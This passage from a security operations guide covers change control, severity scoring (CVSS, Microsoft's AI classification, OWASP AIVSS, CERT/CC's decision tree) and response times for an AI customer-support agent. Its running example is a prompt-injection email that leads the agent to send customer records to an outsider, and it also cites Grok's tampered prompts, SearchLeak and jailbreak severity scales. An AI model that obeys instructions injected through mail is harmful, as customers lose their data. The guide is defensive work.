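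*Let the Agent Do It?* also warns that employees may repeatedly approve requests out of habit or fatigue rather than growing trust. A system that learns from past clicks which requests to approve automatically could therefore turn careless approvals into permanent permissions.

#### Measuring the reviewers

To find out how well its staff check requests, the company should record what the approval box displayed for every request, how long the employee took and what they decided. If a box takes ten seconds to read and an employee approves 60 refunds in a morning at two seconds each, they aren't reading the boxes.

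Test requests give a more direct measure. The company tells staff that it will sometimes insert a fake request that they should refuse, and the payment service discards any they approve. If staff approve 14 of 40 in a month, the failure rate is 35%, though with so few tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 50%. Staff who approve a test find out at once, which may also make them more careful. In a study by Li and colleagues, over 90% of the participants who perceived a risk said they would be more cautious afterwards, but the researchers didn't test whether the caution lasted.

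### Controlling changes to settings

The €100 limit protects the support company only as long as nobody raises it unnoticed. The same applies to every setting that affects what the agent does.

| Change | How it can weaken security | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Removes a warning about instructions in customers' mail | Exact difference between old and new text |
| Model version | New model follows injected instructions more often | Results of the same attack tests on both versions |
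| Permission | Agent can suddenly send data out | Combination with the permissions it already has |
| Filter | Higher threshold lets more attacks through | Simulated attacks, before and after |
| Supplier | New company handles the data or issues the tokens | Access, security contact, logs available |
| Exception | Temporary gap becomes permanent | Owner and end date |

#### From proposal to running system

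The permission that let the support agent email outside addresses took effect on 20 November. With good change control, it would have gone through these steps.

1. An engineer proposes the change so that the agent can write to couriers. The change log stores the old value, the new value, the reason, the time and the engineer's name.
2. A second person sees the exact difference and decides. A careful approver would notice that the agent already reads strangers' mail, and would ask whether a list of the couriers' addresses would be enough.
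3. A release program applies the approved change. Engineers have no permission to edit the live settings themselves, so they can't skip the second step by accident or on purpose.
4. A separate program reads the running settings every five minutes and compares them with the approved version. If they differ, it alerts the security team and the agent's owner.

The comparison in step 4 can use a fingerprint, a short string calculated from the settings. If anyone alters even one character of the settings, the fingerprint changes. The comparison detects changes that bypassed the approval process, including those made by an attacker with an administrator's account. The program that runs it needs its own account so that the attacker can't switch it off, and its alerts, like those about new permission grants, have to reach a second person.

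The fingerprint has to cover the complete instructions that reach the model. Many systems assemble a prompt from several pieces while they run, so a check on one file would miss a change to another. A customer can't fingerprint a model that its supplier hosts, but it can send the model a fixed set of test questions every day, including some injected instructions, and watch for a change in the share the model handles correctly.

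In an emergency, such as an attack at night, one administrator should be able to tighten a setting without waiting for approval. The change should still trigger an alert, and a second person should review it within, say, an hour.

Every exception should have an end date after which the normal setting returns automatically. The internal flag that switched off Anthropic's biological weapons filters for contractors went unnoticed for 11 months. A 30-day limit would have forced someone to look at the flag in the first month.

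Two-person approval can still fail, because both people can make the same mistake. An approver who sees forty changes a day may become as inattentive as an employee who sees forty refund requests. The company can require a second approval only for changes that affect permissions, filters, prompts or logging, and let the rest through with a log entry.

### The unauthorised change to Grok's prompt

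xAI's chatbot Grok, which answers users' posts on the social network X, provides a public example of a change that bypassed review.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| February | An employee makes an unapproved prompt change, by a co-founder's account, and Grok briefly leaves out sources that accuse Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation |
| 14 May, about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time | Someone changes the prompt of the Grok bot on X without authorisation; Grok starts to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions |
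| 15 May | xAI says that it has investigated and reversed the change, and announces new measures |
| 7 July, about 11 p.m. Pacific time | An update to the bot's code brings back old instructions |
| 8 July | Grok posts antisemitic messages and praise for Hitler; xAI switches off its replies |
| 12 July | xAI apologises and explains the cause |

Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* (2025) reports the February change and the time of the May change. xAI hasn't published when it noticed the problem in May or exactly when it restored the prompt. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) appeared about 42 hours after the May change and reported that xAI had already reversed it, so xAI noticed and reversed the change within about 42 hours.

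xAI already had a review process for prompt changes in May, and in its own words someone "circumvented" it. Whoever did so could evidently still alter the live prompt without a second person's agreement. xAI hasn't named the person or explained how they did it. A comparison of the running prompt with the approved one could have raised an alert within minutes, without anyone having to recognise that Grok's answers were strange.

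In the statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees couldn't change the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems missed. Outsiders can criticise the published prompts, but they can't confirm that Grok is running them. They also can't judge the new checks, because xAI gave no details of them.

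The July incident exposed a gap in these measures. xAI attributed it to an update to code that fed instructions to the bot and was separate from the underlying model. The update restored old instructions, including one to reflect the tone of the post that Grok was answering, and Grok then echoed extremist posts. xAI didn't describe the update as unauthorised, so an alert for bypassed review might not have fired. The faulty version ran for about 16 hours despite the promise of round-the-clock monitoring. A check on the complete instructions reaching the model could have caught the old lines, and so could a test before release if it included replies to extremist posts as well as ordinary questions.

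## Rating how severe a threat is

In a single day, the support company may face an agent that can email strangers, a filter whose threshold may be wrong, and a supplier's notice about a flaw in its office assistant. The engineers can't fix everything that day, so someone has to prioritize the work. A rating method helps if two people would give the same flaw the same rating and the worst flaws rank highest, but the available methods for AI systems don't reliably meet either condition.

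### What CVSS measures

The most common method is the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), from FIRST, an association of incident response teams. It scores a vulnerability from 0 to 10. Scores up to 3.9 are Low, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, 7.0 to 8.9 High, and 9.0 or above Critical. Version 4 is the newest, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025), a comparison of four scoring systems, describes version 3 as the most widely used.

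An assessor using version 4 answers a fixed set of questions. The support agent's weakness is that an outsider's email can make it send customer records out of the company. An assessor who treats the agent and its database as one system might answer as follows.

| Question | Support agent |
|---|---|
| Where can the attacker strike from? | Anywhere on the internet |
| How complex is the attack? | Low complexity |
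| Does it need unusual conditions at the target? | No |
| Does the attacker need an account? | No |
| Does a user have to do anything? | No, beyond starting the agent as usual |
| How badly does it harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability? | Low, none, none |
| How badly does it harm other systems? | Not at all |

These answers give a score of 6.9, the top of the Medium band, but assessors rating the same flaw could disagree on two of them. An assessor who counts starting the agent as user interaction gets 5.3, and one who considers the loss of five thousand addresses a high loss of confidentiality gets 8.7, which is nearly Critical.

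The CVSS base score measures what *From Description to Score* (2025) calls intrinsic severity, rather than risk in a particular setting. Optional threat metrics record whether attackers are using the flaw, and optional environmental metrics record how much the affected system matters to one organisation. The National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US government's public catalogue, supplies only the base score, so a company that copies that score has not accounted for its own systems.

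For an agent, the base score also has gaps that the optional metrics don't fill well. It doesn't record whether the agent acts alone or waits for approval, or how often an injection works, although a method that succeeds in 2% of attempts calls for different defences from one that succeeds every time. The answers can also go out of date even if the software stays the same, because the supplier may change the model. *CORTEX* (2025), a proposal for scoring AI risks, similarly argues that CVSS lacks modifiers specific to AI and that weaknesses in AI systems tend to change over time.

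Version 4 improves on its predecessor in one way for agents, by rating harm to other systems separately. An assessor can therefore count damage to everything a hijacked agent can reach through its tools.

### Microsoft's classification for AI systems

Microsoft rates severity with a table of categories instead of a formula. It introduced the AI version in 2023 and explained its reasoning in *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*. A newer version, renamed *Vulnerability Severity and Content Classifications for AI Systems*, has different contents. Microsoft now rates the main cases as follows, with Important as the second-highest level.

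| Weakness | Severity |
|---|---|
| Prompt injection that takes another user's data or uses that user's privileges, with no click | Critical |
| The same, with one or more clicks | Important |
| Prompt injection that only influences the output | None listed |
| Copying a confidential model through its answers | Critical |
| Extracting another user's confidential input | Important |
| Reconstructing confidential training data | Important |
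| Working out whether a confidential record was in the training data | Moderate |
| Extracting the system prompt | Not a vulnerability |

The 2023 version of Microsoft's severity ratings covered system prompt extraction, rated by how confidential the prompt was, and poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model during training. The newer version has neither category. Dropping prompt extraction makes sense if nobody keeps secrets in a prompt, but a company that has put a password or a fraud rule in its own prompt should still treat extraction as a problem.

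Microsoft's severity ratings depend on who is harmed. In 2023 it put most cases out of scope if the manipulated answer reached only the attacker, and rated cases higher if the answer reached other users or affected decisions about them. By that logic, the support agent's flaw is Critical, although its CVSS rating is Medium. An outsider can take other people's data without any employee clicking on anything in the email.

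#### SearchLeak as a test of the table

SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw that an attacker could exploit with a single link, is a good test case because its severity ratings are public. The victim had to click the link once, so the flaw should be rated Important under Microsoft's severity table.

| Rating | Result |
|---|---|
| Microsoft's table, applied to one click | Important |
| Microsoft's published severity | Critical |
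| Microsoft's CVSS 3.1 score | 6.5 (Medium) |
| NVD's CVSS 3.1 score | 7.5 (High) |

Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical even though its own CVSS entry recorded that the attack required user interaction, and its notice gave no reason. Microsoft treats the table as a guideline and considers how easy a flaw is to exploit, so it may have chosen Critical because the attack needed only one click on a genuine Microsoft link. The rating may also reflect the combined effect of three weaknesses, since the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, describes SearchLeak as a chain in which each weakness enabled the next, and a chain can be rated higher than any single weakness in it. The exception is still odd, because Microsoft's Windows classification also allows a reduction from Critical to Important when an attack on a server needs user interaction.

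The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (2026) reports two different CVSS scores for the same flaw, one from Microsoft and one from NVD. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-46401 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+1* (2026) lists the inputs behind a score of 7.5, which differ from Microsoft's only in stating that the victim doesn't have to do anything. That looks wrong for a one-click attack. Because of this one entry, a company with a rule such as "act fast on anything High or above" would have acted on NVD's score but waited on Microsoft's.

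#### Harmful content and jailbreaks

For harmful content, such as instructions for making a weapon, Microsoft decides only whether a report is in scope and doesn't rate its severity. Developers are now working on severity scales for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to bypass its safeguards. Anthropic published an early draft developed with partners. In November, the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, proposed a scale modelled on CVSS. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) says this scale grades a jailbreak by how much capability it gives the attacker, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. A company that sells access to a powerful model would need such a scale, but the support company has little need for one because its attacker wanted addresses.

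### OWASP's AIVSS

OWASP, the non-profit behind the risk lists, has tried to repair CVSS instead of replacing it. Its AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) starts from a CVSS version 4 score and adds points for what the agent can do. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates version 0.8 to 19 March 2026. Westcott (2026), in *AI Risk Scoring Frameworks*, says it was still the current version in July, and no later one has appeared.

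The same flaw can do more damage in an agent with more freedom. OWASP gives the example of a database flaw with a score of 8.0, which is dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the data, interpret it and email it to a competitor.

#### The ten factors

The assessor gives each of ten factors 0, 0.5 or 1. The last column rates the support agent.

| Factor | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | Support agent |
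|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | Acts alone only in tests or on non-critical work | Acts alone in live or critical systems | 1 (small refunds, outgoing mail) |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Reads and writes within tight limits | Broad, powerful tools | 1 (customer database, mail to any address) |
| Language | Structured input only | Natural language for questions, not for actions | Natural language drives actions | 1 |
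| Context | Ignores its surroundings | Uses narrow signals | Broad signals drive decisions | 0.5 (one email and one order) |
| Non-determinism | Same input, same result | Varies within strict limits | Varies widely, weak limits | 1 |
| Opacity | Fully traceable | Partial logs | Nobody can trace why it acted | 0.5 (logs tool calls, not reasons) |
| Persistence | No memory | Remembers one session | Remembers across sessions | 0.5 |
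| Identity | Fixed account | Limited changes of role | Takes on roles as it runs | 0 |
| Multi-agent | Works alone | One or two known agents | Complex networks of agents | 0.5 (a delivery agent) |
| Self-modification | None | Own prompt or settings | Tools, control flow or code | 0 |

The support agent's factor sum is 6.

#### The formula

The first step calculates the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), the number of points to add to the CVSS score:

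AARS = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier.

The second step adds them and allows for the defences in place:

AIVSS = (CVSS + AARS) × mitigation factor.

The assessor rounds the result to one decimal place and reads off the same bands as in CVSS.

| Input | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Threat multiplier | 1.00 | Attackers are using the flaw |
| | 0.97 (default) | A working demonstration or detailed description exists |
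| | 0.50 | No known exploit |
| Mitigation factor | 1.00 (default) | No defences, or weak ones |
| | 0.83 | Some defences, but incomplete, untested or not reliably enforced |
| | 0.67 | Effective, tested and consistently enforced defences |

OWASP barely distinguishes a demonstration from a real attack. It reasons that an attacker can reuse a prompt injection by copying ordinary text, and that AI systems can turn a written description into a working attack.

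For the support agent, we assume that a demonstration exists and that the company has never properly tested its injection filter. The defences count as partial.

AARS = (10 − 6.9) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.80

AIVSS = (6.9 + 1.80) × 0.83 = 7.2

The flaw's rating has risen from the top of Medium to the bottom of High. It would score 8.7 (still High) with no mitigation and 5.8 (Medium) with strong mitigation.

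#### What the formula does to OWASP's own examples

OWASP works through one example for each of its ten core risks, assuming no mitigation. The last column below shows the same calculation with strong mitigation.

| Example | CVSS | Factor sum | AIVSS, no mitigation | AIVSS, strong mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool misuse | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 | 6.6 |
| Access control violation | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
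| Cascading failures | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 | 6.3 |
| Orchestration exploitation | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 | 6.7 |
| Identity impersonation | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 6.2 |
| Memory manipulation | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 | 5.9 |
| Critical systems interaction | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 | 6.1 |
| Supply chain | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 | 6.5 |
| Untraceability | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 | 5.5 |
| Goal manipulation | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 | 4.7 |

CVSS rates three of the examples Critical, three High, three Medium and one Low, while AIVSS rates seven Critical and three High. The AIVSS ratings may be accurate, since OWASP chose examples of serious risks. But they're a poor guide to what to fix first, because a team whose list contains only High and Critical items still needs another way to order it.

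The cause is easy to see once the formula is rearranged. Write *s* for the factor sum divided by 10 and multiplied by the threat multiplier. Then

CVSS + AARS = (1 − *s*) × CVSS + *s* × 10.

The unmitigated score is a weighted average of the CVSS score and 10, where *s* is the weight on 10. For the support agent, *s* is 0.582. If the factors stay the same, a minor flaw in that agent with a CVSS score of 3.0 gets an unmitigated score of 7.1, which is High.

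Mitigation can then move a score into a different severity band. No score before mitigation can exceed 10, so strong mitigation caps the result at 6.7 and partial mitigation caps it at 8.3. With strong mitigation, all ten examples become Medium. A flaw can therefore be Critical only if the assessor considers its defences absent or weak. In the support agent's case, changing the mitigation rating from "partial" to "strong" lowers the score by 1.4 points, as much as lowering the ten factors by eleven half-point steps.

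Strong mitigation can also bring a threat's score below its CVSS score, so the CVSS score isn't the "baseline risk floor" that OWASP describes. This happens in seven of the ten examples and for the support agent (5.8 against 6.9). A lower score for a well-defended flaw is reasonable, since the CVSS base score takes no account of a company's own defences, but a reader who relies on the word "floor" will misread the result.

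OWASP defends the value of 0.67 by arguing that agents behave in ways that even tested defences can't fully anticipate, so no defence should take more than a third off the score. It calls the number provisional, says it came from consensus among the framework's designers, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their defences work. OWASP thus answers people who want a larger reduction, but it doesn't address the opposite worry, that a flaw which lets an attacker take over a whole machine can never rate above Medium once someone has declared its defences strong.

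#### Other weak points

The factors can be hard to apply consistently. In the goal manipulation example, an attacker gradually talks an assistant into pursuing a different goal. OWASP scores the self-modification factor as 1, although its rubric reserves that score for agents that can alter their tools, control flow or code. Scoring the factor as 0.5 would lower the example's overall score to 6.7 and its severity from High to Medium.

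Some features count twice. In the tool misuse example, the agent's connection to internal development tools raises the CVSS score, because the damage can spread to other systems. The same connection also raises the tools and multi-agent factors.

The score may also barely change after a good repair. When AARS is much larger than the CVSS score, OWASP sensibly advises restricting the agent, for instance by removing tools, instead of patching the technical flaw. Suppose the support company does this by limiting outgoing mail to a list of couriers' addresses, which would have blocked the theft. If the assessor changes only the tools factor, from 1 to 0.5, the score falls from 7.2 to 7.1. The score drops noticeably only if the assessor enters the repair as a stronger mitigation or a lower CVSS score.

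Scores from different AIVSS versions aren't comparable either, so a quoted score has to include its version. *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), a security analysis of a protocol that lets agents make payments, uses version 0.5, which averages the CVSS score and the factor sum. Under that version, a threat with a CVSS score of 8.9 can score 6.3, which implies a factor sum of about 4. Version 0.8 would give the same inputs a score of 9.3.

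Westcott, who works for Spektion, a security company that sells a different approach, argues that few organisations can use AIVSS at all. It requires knowledge of the agent's design that the developer has but customers usually lack. OWASP also wants a new assessment after every material change, and Westcott counted 555 stable releases of OpenAI's coding tool Codex between January and mid-July 2026. If only 3% of them were material changes, a customer would have had to rate the same flaw again more than 15 times. This is a burden for companies that run fast-changing products, but less so for the support company, which can tie new ratings to changes in its inventory. Westcott also says that AIVSS can only start from a published CVE, but the formula needs only a CVSS score, which the company can work out itself, and OWASP's ten examples have no CVE numbers.

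#### Why scores shouldn't be averaged

OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores. The scores rank flaws, but the steps between them aren't equal, so going from 5 to 6 doesn't add the same harm as going from 9 to 10. Suppose one agent's four flaws score 9.8, 2.0, 2.0 and 2.0, and another's four each score 4.5. The averages are 3.95 and 4.5, so the second agent looks worse, although only the first has a flaw that needs urgent attention. A report to managers should instead count the flaws in each severity band.

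OWASP also tells assessors to treat scores within a band as equal, so 9.4 and 9.7 get the same priority, but to act on differences that cross a boundary, such as 6.8 and 7.2. This keeps people from arguing over decimals, but makes the boundaries matter more than the method's precision justifies. For example, the support agent's 7.2 would be a 6.7, across the boundary, if the assessor had started from a CVSS score of 5.3. The warning about unequal steps also applies to the formula, which adds up ten judgements and multiplies the total by a gap between scores.

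### SSVC, a decision tree instead of a score

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) produces a decision about how soon to act, rather than a score. The assessor answers a few questions and looks up the decision in a table. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of vulnerabilities, developed SSVC.

In an SSVC table, one serious answer can determine the outcome, whereas a sum would dilute its effect. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reproduces a table that combines a system's importance to the organisation's mission with the possible harm to the public. If that harm is irreversible, the impact is high even when the system hardly matters to the organisation.

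SSVC also records separately facts that a score combines. In January, Microsoft published a Copilot flaw, CVE-2026-24307, with a score of 9.3. The public record also includes an assessment by CISA, which uses a four-factor version of SSVC. CISA listed no known exploitation and no way to automate the attack, but total control for an attacker who succeeds.

CERT/CC's *AIVSS*, a draft decision tree for AI agents, has three questions. Its introduction is still a placeholder, and it shares its name with OWASP's formula. OWASP says its project is working on the SSVC approach to complement its scores.

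1. **Is anyone exploiting the flaw?** The answers are "none", "public PoC" (a published proof of concept or a well-known method) and "active".
2. **How much can the agent do?** A copilot works under human oversight, with tight limits and no right to run code. A specialist has significant autonomy within one field and can use powerful tools. A prime mover has broad autonomy and can direct other systems or change its own logic.
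3. **How far could the damage spread?** "Contained" damage stays with the agent, one user's data or a non-critical system. "Significant" damage hits a major business function. "Critical" damage threatens the whole organisation, public safety or critical infrastructure.

The three questions have 27 combinations of answers, each leading to one of four outcomes. In SSVC generally, "defer" means taking no action for now, "scheduled" means acting during the next regular maintenance, "out-of-cycle" means acting sooner than that, and "immediate" means dropping other work to act now.

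| Agent and possible damage | No known exploit | Public PoC | Active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot, contained | Defer | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, significant | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Copilot, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Specialist, contained | Scheduled | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle |
| Specialist, significant | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
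| Specialist, critical | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, contained | Scheduled | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, significant | Out-of-cycle | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |
| Prime mover, critical | Immediate | Immediate | Immediate |

#### The support agent in the tree

The support agent issues small refunds and sends mail without approval, so it's a specialist. A leak of its customer records would disrupt a major business function, so the damage is significant. Prompt injection by email is a well-known method, so the answer to the first question is "public PoC". The outcome is out-of-cycle, which means the company should repair the flaw before the next regular maintenance but doesn't need to call staff in overnight.

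Counting the five thousand leaked records as a "widespread data breach", which CERT/CC lists under critical damage, would not change the outcome for a specialist with a public PoC. Trying the neighbouring rows is a quick way to find which disagreements affect the outcome. Whether the agent is a copilot or a specialist does affect it, because a copilot with the same answers could wait for scheduled maintenance.

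After the theft, the first answer in the tree should change to "active" and the outcome to "immediate". The AIVSS score rises only from 7.2 to 7.3. The tree is clearly better on this point, because an attack in progress needs an urgent response.

The draft's definition of "active" requires shared, reliable evidence of attacks and credible public reporting, which suits a flaw in a product that thousands of companies use. But the support company's flaw comes from its own settings, and the only evidence of the attack is in its own logs. Read literally, the definition would leave the answer at "public PoC" until there was credible public reporting of the theft. The company should write into its own rules that a confirmed attack on its own systems counts as active.

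| Method | Support agent, before the theft | After the theft |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS version 4 base score | 6.9 (Medium) | 6.9 (Medium) |
| Microsoft's table | Critical | Critical |
| AIVSS version 0.8, partial mitigation | 7.2 (High) | 7.3 (High) |
| CERT/CC's draft tree | Out-of-cycle | Immediate |

For a company of this size, the tree is the most practical choice because it takes minutes, produces a decision, and lets colleagues see which answer they disagree about. The ten AIVSS factors are still useful as a checklist when engineers look for ways to restrict an agent. Nobody has yet shown that either method predicts which flaws in agents go on to cause harm.

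### Rating an incident under way

All these methods rate weaknesses. An incident needs its own rating, because its severity can differ widely from that of any weakness involved. Microsoft rated SearchLeak Critical, but there were no known attacks on customers. In the Salesloft Drift theft, attackers used valid tokens to steal data from hundreds of companies, and there was no flaw in Salesforce to score.

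A vulnerability rating is based on what an attacker could do and may stay the same for months, while an incident rating is based on what is happening, so it can change within the hour. The support company could use four levels.

| Level | Criterion | Support-agent case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The attacker can extend the attack to other systems, or people are in danger | A thief controls an administrator's account in the identity system |
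| 2 | Serious harm has happened, and the attacker may be able to continue | The agent has mailed out thousands of records and its tokens still work |
| 3 | A real attack has done limited harm | The agent has sent one customer's address to a stranger |
| 4 | An attempt has failed | The filter has blocked the email |

The analyst's severity rating covers harm that the evidence can't yet rule out as well as harm it proves. When the analyst opens the alert on Wednesday at 15:00, the log shows one strange email to an outside address. That alone would be level 3. But the agent can read the whole customer database, and nobody has checked how many records it queried, so the incident starts at level 2. By 16:00, the query log confirms that choice. If it had shown a single record, the analyst could have lowered the level after an hour, though some colleagues would have lost their afternoon to the incident.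 Salesloft made the opposite error when its first notice wrongly told some customers that they weren't affected.

Once an administrator has revoked the tokens, the attacker can't continue and fewer people need to work on the incident, but the five thousand customers are no better off. The company should therefore record two severity levels, the current one for deciding who works on the incident and the highest one for later work such as reports and statistics. With a single field, a large theft that was contained quickly would be recorded as a small one.

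An agent also makes it harder to choose a severity level, because a harmful action may have no attacker behind it. The scale should still apply. If the support agent mails out five thousand records because it misunderstood an instruction, the customers lose as much as they would in an attack, and the agent may do it again.

### Who may change a rating

Several parties rate the same flaw. The supplier often scores flaws in its own products and has reasons to prefer a low number. This doesn't always lead to a low rating. Microsoft, for example, gave SearchLeak a higher label than its own table suggests. NVD may publish a second score. Neither the supplier nor NVD knows how the support company uses the product, so the company may set its own priority, but it should record that priority beside the published scores without replacing them.

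OWASP divides the work of rating a threat among people in the company. Developers explain what the agent can do, security operations staff describe the defences and logs, and the system's owner says how much the business depends on it. A security lead checks the inputs and is responsible for the result. The owner contributes facts but shouldn't decide the rating, because a lower one usually gives the owner more time to respond.

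A threat's severity rating should be easy to raise and hard to lower, because a mistaken increase wastes some hours of work, while a mistaken decrease can leave customers exposed for weeks.

| Change | Who may make it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Raise a vulnerability's rating | Any analyst, at once | A working attack, a report of attacks elsewhere, or a new tool or permission |
| Lower a vulnerability's rating | Security lead, with a second person | Repeated attack tests on the version now running |
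| Raise an incident's level | Analyst on duty, at once | Any credible sign of wider access or harm |
| Lower an incident's current level | Person leading the response, with a second person | Logs showing that the attacker's access has ended and how far it went |

Claims of strong mitigation need the closest review because they change an AIVSS score more than anything else. OWASP asks for defences that have been tested and that work consistently in real operation. A filter that recognises injected text can rarely meet this standard, because even 150 failed attacks don't rule out a success rate of 2%. A list of permitted addresses enforced by the mail server can meet it more easily, because the server refuses every other address regardless of what the model has read. Engineers can test the list directly, including what happens when it fails to load. The mitigation isn't strong if the server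 then lets all mail through.

The evidence must also be up to date. OWASP lists material changes, new attack methods and scheduled risk reviews as reasons for a new assessment. It adds that changes can together create a risk that none of them creates alone, as the support agent's two mail permissions did.

Each change of rating goes into the change log, together with the method and its version, the evidence and every input. The inputs matter most because they let two assessors who later disagree about a rating of 7.2 see whether they differ over the agent, the attacker or the defences, and test that one point.

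## Setting response times

How long the support company has to act depends mainly on how quickly an attacker can do harm, so deadlines should start from that speed. A High rating alone doesn't establish whether the company has an hour or a month.

### How fast attackers work

The security companies CrowdStrike (2026) and Mandiant publish yearly figures from intrusions they have observed or investigated. Mandiant's figures are from *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026). The two companies' figures cover different stretches of time, although people often quote them together.

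| Figure for 2025 | Starts at | Ends at | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout time, 29 minutes (CrowdStrike) | First access | Move to another machine or account | Average, criminal groups only |
| Hand-off time, 22 seconds (Mandiant) | First group's access | Hand-off to a second group | Median |
| Dwell time, 14 days (Mandiant) | Start of the intrusion | Detection | Median |
| Time to exploit, −7 days (Mandiant) | Release of the patch | Exploitation | Estimated mean |

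Breakout time comes closest to a deadline, because it is the time a team has before an intrusion spreads. CrowdStrike reports an average of 29 minutes, 65% faster than in 2024, which implies an earlier average of about 48 minutes. Its fastest case took 27 seconds. The average is a generous figure to plan with, because breakout times can run to many hours and a few slow intruders pull it up. More than half of intruders are probably faster than 29 minutes.

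Hand-off time applies when one criminal group breaks in and another carries out the theft or extortion. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds, partly because the first group increasingly installs the second group's tools during the original infection, which makes the hand-off almost automatic. The second group doesn't necessarily start copying files that quickly, but a team can no longer count on having hours to deal with a routine malware alert. Kutscher advises treating such alerts as high priority.

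Dwell time, the time an intruder goes undetected, depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers. The median rose from 11 days to 14, and for espionage it was 122. Intruders using BRICKSTORM malware have stayed for nearly 400 days, so even a company that keeps its logs for a year could lose the record of how they got in. An intruder may take the data on the first day, so a long dwell time doesn't give a team longer to respond.

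The negative time to exploit means that attackers started using flaws, on average, a week before the supplier released a patch. Most exploitation could still have come after the patch, because a few very early attacks can pull down the mean. For example, if attackers exploit one flaw 41 days before its patch and two others 10 days after theirs, the mean is also minus seven days. When attackers exploit a flaw before its patch is released, a deadline for installing patches can't prevent the first attacks, so the team has to rely on detection and containment.

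Both firms sell security services and benefit if customers believe that attackers are getting faster. Their cases also aren't a random sample of intrusions. CrowdStrike links the acceleration to AI, while Kutscher attributes the vast majority of successful intrusions to human and systemic failures. The figures are good evidence that a response that takes hours is often too slow, but they don't justify choosing a limit of 29 minutes over one of 20 or 40.

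### A time budget

To stop an intruder before breakout, a team has to satisfy

detection + decision + containment < time the attacker needs.

Suppose the attacker needs 29 minutes. If detection takes 10 minutes and the decision takes 15, containment has to take less than 4. An administrator can revoke a token in that time, but can't also reach the head of customer service, explain the alert and wait for permission, so somebody has to authorise containment beforehand.

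The support company could write a rule that authorizes the analyst on duty to revoke the support agent's tokens and stop its outgoing mail as soon as the agent sends an outsider another customer's details. The analyst would inform the head of customer service afterwards. The rule would also shorten the decision, because the analyst would only have to check whether the agent had sent such details.

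How sure the analyst should be depends on the cost of a mistake. Say that stopping the agent for an hour costs €300, because employees have to answer the mail themselves, and that letting a real theft run for another hour costs €30,000. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if the chance that the alert is real exceeds

300 / 30,000 = 1%.

Most people would want more certainty than that before interrupting a service, which is a good reason to do the calculation in advance. Interrupting the service on so little certainty works only for rare alerts, because a filter that raises 1,000 false alarms a day would keep the agent switched off permanently.

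The support agent's attacker doesn't need to break out, so the team has much less than 29 minutes to respond. CrowdStrike describes one intrusion in which data started to leave within four minutes, and in the support-agent case it took less than one minute. If the agent sends out one record a second, a team that contains the attack after 25 minutes has still lost 1,500 records. A limit of ten records per message would cut the loss from the attacker's email to ten records. A fast response can't replace such a limit, but it reduces the damage from attacks that get around it.

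### Whether the team can keep up

A deadline also has to fit the number of cases. For a simple queue,

average time per case = 1 / (cases closed per hour − cases arriving per hour).

The time per case includes the wait and the work. A team that can close 4 cases an hour spends 15 minutes working on each.

| | 3 cases arrive per hour | 3.8 cases arrive per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per case | 1 h | 5 h |
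| Average number of open cases | 3 | 19 |
| Cases that wait over 15 minutes before work starts | 58% | 90% |

Arrivals rise by about a quarter, and the time per case becomes five times as long. Even in the first column, where the team has a quarter of its time free, it would miss a 15-minute deadline for acknowledging cases for more than half of them.

The formula assumes that cases arrive independently at a steady average rate, and that the team handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. It also assumes that the work per case varies widely, with many short cases and a few very long ones. The figures are averages over a long period. Actual delays may well be longer, because alerts come in bursts (one attacker can set off forty in ten minutes) and many teams have nobody working at night.

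The easiest assumption to change is that the team handles cases in order of arrival. If one case in ten is urgent and the team drops other work for it, urgent cases take 16 minutes on average, which is 44 minutes less than before, and the rest take 65, which is five minutes more. Without a rule like this, a company can't promise quick containment unless it pays for a team that is idle most of the day.

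If arrivals double from 3 to 6 an hour, the formula no longer applies. The backlog grows by two cases every hour until the team closes more cases or turns some away.

### Twice as many flaws, few of them exploited

Teams that fix software faced such a doubling in 2026. Cornelißen (2026), in *100.000 CVEs*, reports that VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, had counted 100,222 CVE entries for the year by 13 November. Another count, CVE.ICU, was at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. VulnCheck attributes most of the new entries to people searching code with AI.

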